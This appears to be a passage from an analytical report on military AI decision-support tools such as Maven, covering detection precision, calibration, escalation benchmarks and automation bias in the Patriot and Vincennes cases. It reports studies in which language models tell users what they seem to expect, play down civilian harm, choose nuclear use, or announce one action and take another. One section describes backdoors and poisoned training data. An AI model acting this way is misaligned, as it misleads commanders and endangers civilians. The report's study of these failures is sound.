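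The fuller picture is also useful for work other than attacks. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Central Command Operations Official Outlines Expansive Uses Of Maven Smart System*, Rear Admiral Liam Hulin of Central Command said that Maven helps the command keep a constant watch across land, sea, air and other domains. Staff have also used it for disaster relief, where they need to know which roads are open and where supplies are. A map that looks complete can still omit something important, but staff were more likely to miss things when they relied on scattered systems and printouts.

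### Tools that draft and compare plans

Officials use "course of action" to mean either little more than a choice of weapon for one target or a plan for a whole operation. Stanley has used it in the first sense, describing Maven as moving from a target to a course of action and then to a strike, all in one system. Army planners use it in the second sense, for a plan that covers details such as which route a brigade takes to a bridge, when it moves and how it gets fuel. Such a plan is much harder to generate and check.

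Planning software can start by using a language model to draft several plans from the commander's instructions, or a search program to try many combinations of routes, units and timings. It then removes plans that break a fixed limit, such as the amount of fuel available. If the records are wrong, this check can approve a plan that the units cannot carry out. For example, if a tank company reports 4,200 gallons of fuel but its vehicles hold only 3,600, the software would accept a route that needs 4,000.

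Next, the software may simulate each remaining plan, perhaps a thousand times with small changes in weather, delays and losses. If a plan works in 700 of the thousand runs, its estimated success rate is 70 percent, but only under the simulation's assumptions. If every run assumes that the enemy will defend a bridge, and the enemy blows it up instead, the estimate no longer applies.

The software can then score the plans on the commander's priorities and rank them. Suppose the direct route scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for saving fuel, while a slower route scores 6 and 8. If speed counts for 60 percent of the total, the direct route wins by 7.0 to 6.8. If the two count equally, the slower route wins by 7.0 to 6.5. This small change in the weights reverses the recommendation, so the commander needs to see the weights and, ideally, set them.

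Palantir lists AI-enabled planning among Maven's capabilities, but little public detail exists about how it works. In a 2023 demonstration of the company's language-model software, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and started carrying one out from the same screen. The demonstration used an imagined scenario and planned features, so it shows what Palantir wanted to build but not how well the software performs.

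In a series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force compared planning software with people by having both develop courses of action for the same kinds of problem. Major General Robert Claude said in September 2025 that the software took seconds where people took minutes and produced more options, but that some of these were not workable. The Air Force reported better results from a later round.

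Speed alone is a poor measure of such tools because someone has to check what they produce. If software writes ten plans in ten seconds and an experienced officer needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking all ten takes two and a half hours. Three plans written by people who already understand them may be ready sooner. A fair trial would give the software and the human planners the same information, hide from the graders who wrote which plan, and measure the time until a commander has a workable plan. It should also include a team using the software, since that is how staffs would normally plan.

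Planning tools could help even if they were no better than people at writing plans. A tired, short-handed staff may produce one serious plan and two weak ones for show. Software can quickly add a real alternative or notice that the preferred plan needs more fuel than is available. If the staff draft their own plan before they look at the software's, they are less likely to settle for whatever it suggests.

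### Systems outside the United States

Ukraine's own system, Delta, began with a volunteer group that flew drones. It is a shared digital map on which units post drone video, sightings and other reports of enemy forces. Like Maven, it combines separate reports into one picture for commanders, and its developers have improved it during a full-scale war.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Alliance members had already taken part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Maven can show users only the data their role and clearance allow, which makes it practical for allies to share a system without sharing every secret. But two officers looking at the same place may see different evidence. If the report about workers in the warehouse is restricted to Americans, an allied officer could agree to a strike without knowing that the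 report exists.

Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up command decisions in what they call "intelligentised" warfare. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown researcher, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts also saw several technical obstacles that might keep their forces from benefiting. Such articles show what officers and scholars are discussing, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese forces have deployed or how well it works.

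## How recommendations go wrong

A recommendation can be wrong even when the underlying records are correct and the reader is careful. A vision model used to find rocket launchers and a language model used to draft plans make different mistakes for different reasons.

### Rare targets

Suppose a vision model examines 10,000 objects in a day's images, and 100 of them are rocket launchers. The model detects 95 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of everything else. It marks 95 launchers, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless objects, such as lorries carrying pipes. The analyst gets 590 alerts, of which about 16 percent are right.

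A tool's precision is the percentage of its alerts that are true. This percentage varies greatly with how common the targets are, even if the tool stays the same.

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

This tool classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A vendor could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, even though a program that never raised an alarm would classify 9,900 correctly.

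In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) works through an almost identical case involving explosives in air cargo. The machine's detection and false-alarm rates look good to developers, but most of the alarms that operators get are false. Cazares suggests sending only the flagged items to a second, more expensive system. In the example, the second system keeps 88 of the 90 real threats that the first one found and clears 480 of its 500 false alarms, which raises precision from 15 to 81 percent. Its task is easier because threats are much more common among the flagged items. However, like any check on an agent's work, the second system has to make different mistakes from the first, so radar would be better than another model that uses the same image.

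The staff could also raise the score an object needs before the model marks it. To reach 90 percent precision in the invented case without missing any launchers, the model could wrongly mark only about ten of the 9,900 harmless objects. A threshold that strict would probably miss some launchers too. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in screening people for threats. In its analysis, requiring more matching signs removes false alarms very quickly at first, but beyond a certain point it also loses many real targets.

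Maven had this problem from the start. In an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that its first algorithms in Somalia picked up everything. They also judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes around detected objects flickered on and off. Analysts soon stopped using them. After a specialist helped adjust the display, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. A tool with low precision can therefore still be useful if a false alert leads only to a second look. The invented model, with 16 percent precision, could help analysts decide where to look, but nobody should use its alerts as a target list.

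### Confidence scores

Users naturally read a vision model's score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of being right, which is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If a model that detects launchers is calibrated, about 180 of 200 alerts with a score of 0.9 should be launchers. Testers check calibration by grouping alerts with similar scores and counting the correct ones in each group.

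Developers trained an experimental Air Force targeting program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. At those rates, an analyst who followed up 200 alerts would expect to find 180 missiles but would find about 50. The test is some years old and involved one experimental program, but it shows why a high score does not guarantee reliability in new conditions.

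Calibration can also fail when the images look the same but the share of launchers changes. If developers tune the invented model in an area where 10 percent of objects are launchers, its alerts should average a score of about 0.68. In an area where only 1 percent are launchers, similar objects will get similar scores, but only 16 percent of the alerts will be right. Someone has to adjust the scores for the new area, which requires at least a rough estimate of how common launchers are there.

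A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. In the invented case, 1 percent of the objects are launchers, so a model that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the launchers.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A vision model learns whatever separates targets from other objects in its training images. If nearly all the tanks in those images stood on sand, the model may rely partly on the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale ground. That contrast disappears in a forest. The developers may not notice the problem, because their test images probably came from the same desert.

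Maven's models were trained largely on drone video of the Middle East. When US forces used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The models couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. The Maven team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the models, and the scores began to recover.

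These figures come from one reporter's sources, and the interview doesn't explain how the testers counted errors. But the pattern fits Simpson's account and what soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed when the weather changed. Retraining works, but it takes time, and a force that relies on AI for speed may need it most in the first days of a war, before anyone has collected images of the new battlefield. To prepare, the Maven team has been gathering images of Chinese ships since 2023 and now has a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, although Manson says accuracy at sea is still disappointing. On a vessel with only one camera, a drop of spray can interfere with tracking.

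Enemies also change their behaviour. If launchers parked in the open keep getting hit, crews will start parking them under roofs or among lorries. The model's record from the previous month will then overstate how well it works, even though the terrain and season are the same.

Language models have trouble with difficult settings too. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. All nine models also did worse when one side was more than three times as strong as the other. Li and colleagues suggest that training texts contain a lot about conventional wars between states and less about insurgencies. But urban fighting is also harder for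 human planners, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop.

### Deception and tampering

Armies have long used decoys and camouflage. A trick that works once against a model may work on every image the model processes, whereas human analysts might disagree among themselves and start asking questions.

An enemy may also tamper with the tool. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how someone could corrupt the training data so that the model learns subtle errors, or plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not claim that they have occurred in a military system. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden trigger because the testers don't know what to look for. A force has to control who supplies its models and data, record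 every change, and compare important results with a source that doesn't rely on the same model.

Fast retraining rescued Maven's models in Ukraine, but a team that hurries to train on battlefield images has less time to check them, and the enemy partly controls what those images show.

### What language models get wrong

Because a language model produces likely text, it can invent facts. If an officer asks which enemy battalion holds a bridge and none of the reports names it, the model may supply a plausible battalion in the same confident style as the rest of its answer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, add that models leave things out and cannot "know" by themselves when relevant context is missing. Testers can include questions that the documents don't answer and count how often the model responds that the answer is missing.

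Models may also agree with what the user seems to expect. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. In the warehouse case, one officer might ask the model to confirm that the building is empty, and another might ask who could be inside. If the reports are identical but the answers differ, the wording of the question has affected the estimate. A staff can easily run this check without knowing how many people are in the warehouse.

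Legal mistakes seem to come mainly from failing to identify that a rule applies. When Li and colleagues tested the models at decision points where the laws of war mattered, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 percent of cases and the smallest Llama model in 31 percent. Models that identified more of the relevant legal limits complied more often. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and also found serious gaps.

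In *WARBENCH*, three language models did the marking, using checklists written by military lawyers. All three were also among the nine models tested, and a model may score its own reasoning too highly. The large gap between the best and worst models is probably real, but a difference of a few points between the leading ones may not be.

Some models refused to answer certain scenarios, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of them. The three leading commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. Versions configured for military use may refuse less often. A staff still has to find out beforehand what its model will refuse, because its members may have stopped practising the task by hand.

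### Inconsistent and escalatory advice

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different advice. In 2024, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* found that each of the five models it tested gave answers to the same question that differed in substance as well as wording.

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of these prompts, ranging from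 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini.

Agreement across five runs is a demanding standard, because a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would meet it only about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). It is more worrying that on 24 percent of escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would have no reason to suspect that the next answer might be so different. Consistency also does not guarantee good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

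The advice also depended on the country. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

In a 2024 study of escalation, Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models and examined which targets they chose. Every model attacked some civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an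 average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians later in a crisis than at the start.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

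GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline (17 percent) and in every game with one. Payne's percentages rest on few cases, since each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its match against itself. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Counting each model's plays separately, three of the 42 reached all-out nuclear war, but in two of these the model had chosen a lesser step and the game's random-accident rule escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

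Elbaum and Panter argue that such results have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and made changes that any user could make. Lowering the randomness setting from 1 to nearly 0 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They ran each version only ten times and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An adviser that always urged restraint would score very well on this test but might still give bad advice to a country facing invasion. Still, the experiment shows that a short instruction can matter as much as the choice of model.

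The main objection to all these studies is that a simulation is not a deployed tool. Maven's language model is used to help analysts search and summarise reports, not to make a country's decisions. Jensen and colleagues accept that their multiple-choice questions don't approximate real use. When they let models reject the options in a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation instead. Comparing the two 2026 nuclear studies strengthens the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen's questions, while the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study.

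It would therefore be a mistake to use any of these percentages to predict what a military tool will recommend. The studies do show that models differ from one another, and that the same model can change its advice depending on the deadline, the country or the instructions. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested Grok, whose speed Maven's users have praised, so even their rough comparisons don't cover it.

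### Testing before release

A laboratory score measures how a tool did on one set of examples. It is useful for comparing two versions of the tool or for rejecting one that fails even under easy conditions. It predicts results in the field only if the examples resemble those found there, and when targets are rare, testers must label many objects to get enough examples. If testers draw 1,000 objects at random and 1 percent are launchers, they will have about ten launchers. A model that finds nine of them could have a true detection rate from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. To measure a 95 percent rate to within two points, the testers need about 450 launchers, which means labelling 45,000 objects.

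Testers usually have to add extra launchers to the test to save work. That is fine for measuring detection, but it makes precision look much better than it will be in use. Testers should report the detection and false-alarm rates for each type of terrain, so that a unit can work out the precision for its own area.

The correct answers also come from people, who make mistakes. Project Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label images, and some became so fed up that they scrawled swear words on the images. The US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract just for labelling. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rare. In one experiment, where 10 percent of the items were positive, individuals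 missed more than half of the positive items, and combining more people's judgements did not help. If labellers overlook a launcher that the model finds, the test will count the model's correct alert as a false alarm.

An AI model's plans are harder to check than its image classifications. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the Army War College, points out that someone can in principle verify whether a vehicle is a tank and retrain the model if it was wrong. A plan can't be verified this way, so testers need experienced officers to judge it. Jensen and colleagues recommend running each question several times, shuffling the order of the options and reporting how often the answers agree. These steps measure whether a model is stable, which is useful to know even when people can't agree on the right answer.

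The 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Mobile Brigade trained language models on military doctrine, gave each staff section its own assistant, and took the models to one of the Army's most realistic exercises in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said the brigade did not use the models to develop courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). That criticism may not apply to planning software that searches for routes on a map. The models were much more useful for writing orders. The brigade could issue a warning order, which gives units early notice of a mission, in under half an hour, and battalions had 72 hours to prepare their defences.

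The brigade also used AI to process more than 25,000 reports in ten days, or about one every 35 seconds. Bell said this helped it respond faster than the opposing force, but Breaking Defense gives no count of errors. An error rate of 1 percent would mean more than 250 mistakes. The exercise was a good opportunity to measure the error rate, because exercise organisers can know where the opposing force really was.

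### Monitoring and updates

Once a unit is using a tool, its analysts can record which alerts turn out to be right. A falling share of correct alerts is an early sign that the season, the enemy or the camera has changed. But this record doesn't cover the targets the tool missed. In the invented case, five launchers are hidden among 9,410 objects that the model did not mark. An analyst who checked 500 of those objects at random would have only about a 24 percent chance of finding any of the launchers. It takes less work to add images of known launchers from time to time and count how many the model marks.

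An update can invalidate an earlier test result. Suppose developers retrain a model for snow, and its accuracy in snow rises from 30 to 60 percent while its accuracy in the desert falls from 90 to 80 percent. The average rises from 60 to 70 percent, but a unit in the desert now has a worse tool. To catch this, developers can keep a fixed set of old cases from every type of terrain and run each new version on all of it before release.

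Smaller changes to a system can also affect its recommendations. To fit a language model onto a laptop or a vehicle's computer, engineers often compress it by storing its internal numbers less precisely. Li and colleagues compressed three small models from 16 bits per number to four. The smallest Llama model's compliance with the laws of war dropped from 31 percent to 7.5 percent, and its tactical decisions also got worse. These models were already too poor to trust, and the researchers did not compress the larger ones, so the loss might be smaller for a better model. Still, testing the full version doesn't show how the compressed one will perform. Elbaum and Panter more than halved the escalation score with new instructions alone, which suggests that a change of instructions also calls for another test.

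The Army wants to make such changes easier. In the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, an official describes a system that would let soldiers and developers adjust models in the field. They could then repair a failing model in days instead of months. But two brigades could soon be using different versions of the same tool, so each needs to record which version it has and rerun the fixed tests after every change.

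### Public results for fielded systems

Bloomberg reported that Maven's models scored 60 percent in tests and human analysts scored 84 percent. These figures don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of the models' detections would be correct. Manson says that Maven's testers struggled to judge the algorithms partly because they had no human baseline, so the 84 percent may come from a later or narrower test.

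Other public evidence is less exact. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a "C". His grade is a useful opinion from an experienced user, but it can't be compared with a later version's performance. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her Maven's errors could be controlled rather well, and she said this requires continual testing. Congress has required DoD to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. A short table could present Maven's current results, with the model version, the test date, and the missed targets and false alarms in desert, forest, city and snow. DoD could probably leave out the most sensitive details.

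## When people follow or reject the machine's advice

An accuracy figure for Maven would describe only the software. A person still has to decide whether to follow each recommendation, and may follow a wrong one or reject a correct one.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms a rocket launcher because the software has marked a lorry carrying pipes as one. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came. If software normally flags suspicious fuel reports but fails to flag a platoon's report of "No change", the battalion S-4 may pass the figure on without telephoning anyone to check. Errors of omission are harder to investigate because there may be no decision to look up.

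Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output even when it is likely to be right. An S-4 who has seen the fuel forecast fail once may go back to adding up the platoons' reports, even if the forecast is usually more accurate.

A person can make a wrong decision without being biased. If a tool is right 95 percent of the time and the analyst has no way to check it, accepting its advice is sensible, even though the advice will be wrong one time in 20. The aim is calibrated trust, which sometimes means trusting the machine almost completely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

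### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it closer to an autonomous weapon than to a staff tool. But soldiers also had to judge whether its classifications were right, and official investigators have examined what happened when soldiers accepted wrong classifications.

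On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed without the crew knowing. As the aircraft descended towards its base, a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The soldiers sent an electronic query, got no reply and fired. The missile killed both men on board.

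The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, including training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If it had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

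But the crew also had very little to check the software against. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. It had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq had. A more sceptical crew would have had the same information, so automation bias explains only part of this accident.

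The second accident happened after commanders had added a human check. The fullest account is in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's later effort to improve its operators' vigilance. After the Tornado's loss, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. FlightGlobal dates the accident to 2 April.

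An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight, and it recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The officer either had not known or had forgotten what "ready" would do in automatic mode, and the crews had acted as the Army had trained them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to DoD, blamed a mismatch between Patriot and the war. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. Real targets were so rare that if the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

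Within weeks, commanders went from trusting Patriot too much to hardly using it. The system engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. After the second accident, however, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that permission often cannot arrive in time to stop a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. This did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

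### The Vincennes in 1988

Researchers sometimes cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official inquiry contradicts this account. In the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was a matter for human judgement.

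On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. The ship fired about seven minutes after first detecting the plane. The missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

The crew made two mistakes in reading its instruments. First, it identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. An operator's equipment had picked up a military identification signal, which the airliner was not sending. The operator had pointed the equipment at the Bandar Abbas airfield, and it did not follow a moving target unless someone adjusted it, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The signal never appeared again, but most of the team was already convinced that the airliner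 was an F-14.

The second mistake was about the airliner's altitude. A petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at his own console. The air-defence officer told investigators that he had worked with these people, knew they were reliable and had no reason to doubt them. A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously rejects data that don't fit.

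The crew of the Vincennes accepted one misleading reading from a machine and misreported an accurate one. Neither mistake was a rejection of a machine's advice, so the incident is a better example of people trusting one another's reports when they could have checked the instruments than of algorithm aversion.

Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching fast, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Both still defended Rogers's final decision, which he had less than a minute to make while also fighting the gunboats.

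### What the experiments measured

An error rate can't be calculated from accidents, because nobody counts how often crews correctly followed or overruled a system. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. They practised on five pictures and then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

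People with the least AI background had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer when the adviser was an algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners trust AI too little, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to trusting it the right amount.

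The curve alone doesn't establish this, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who rarely switch may be rejecting good advice along with bad. Stronger evidence is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

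The participants were also not very good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers on five practice pictures, barely better than guessing between "friendly" and "enemy". People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and those who got every practice picture right changed their answer in response to AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

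Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main comparison, they used only the easier pictures, where a participant could check the advice against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Rounds counted |
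|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) | 516 and 1,592 |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) | 516 and 1,592 |
| Modelled chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only rounds with wrong advice |

The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. Each cadet saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. That is close to the 516 in the first row, so the row apparently includes rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 7.8 percent, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18 percent. Both figures nearly match the model's, so the model's rates are the better guide to how often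 people follow a tool's wrong advice.

The rejection figures are harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 percent. That figure is hard to believe, and it probably includes cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice. In practice the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. At that rate, about 199 of the 258 first answers would have been right already, leaving about 59 that the advice could have corrected. The cadets would have rejected it in about 30 of those, or half.

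Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts can't establish that. The groups may also differ despite their similar totals. The civilians were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, so fewer of their "rejections" would have been cases of agreement.

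The finding about wrong advice is stronger. Only someone who starts with the right answer can be misled into changing it, so the cadets, who were better at the task, had more opportunities to make this mistake and still made it less often. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a better-tested tool is generally sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one, so an unjustified claim from a vendor might also sway the cadets.

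The study does not show that military training caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots became popular. The cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and they had not yet served as officers. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the adviser had missed.

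Paul Lushenko's research on serving US officers helps a little with the second of these gaps. His 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that vary in several features at once. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with an earlier survey of cadets, as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it. This evidence is reassuring about officers' attitudes, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong recommendation on a screen.

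### When trust pays

The effect of trust depends on how accurate the person and the tool are. Suppose an analyst decides whether each vehicle is a launcher, and gives a first answer before seeing the tool's. The analyst's first answer is right with probability h, and the tool's answer is right with probability a. An analyst who starts with the right answer switches to wrong advice with probability w, and one who starts with the wrong answer switches to right advice with probability r.

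The final answer can be right in two ways. The analyst may start right and stay right, either because the tool agrees or because it is wrong and fails to persuade. Or the analyst may start wrong, receive right advice and accept it. Adding the two gives:

accuracy = h[a + (1 − a)(1 − w)] + (1 − h)ar

This assumes that there are only two possible answers and that the analyst and the tool make mistakes independently. The table shows the results for an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time when working alone (h = 0.8).

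| Analyst | w | r | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.5 | 87% | 77% |
| Trusting | 0.6 | 0.9 | 91% | 65% |
| Discerning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 95% | 81% |
| Always follows it | 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |

The trusting analyst scores four percentage points higher than the cautious one with the good tool but 12 points lower with the bad tool, and would do much better to switch the bad tool off. The two analysts score the same when the tool is right 80 percent of the time, which is also the analysts' own accuracy. A tool's accuracy can fall below 80 percent when it snows or the enemy changes its habits, and users may not notice.

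The right-hand column also resembles the West Point experiment, in which the advice was right about half the time. Anyone who ignored all of it would have scored perfectly on avoiding automation bias. The cadets' reluctance to switch helped them there, but it might make them less accurate with a tool that was right 90 percent of the time.

The discerning analyst does better than the cautious and trusting ones with either tool, by accepting most of the right advice and little of the wrong. Telling staff to trust a tool more tends to make them accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, and telling them to trust it less tends to reduce both. To accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong, staff need some way of telling them apart.

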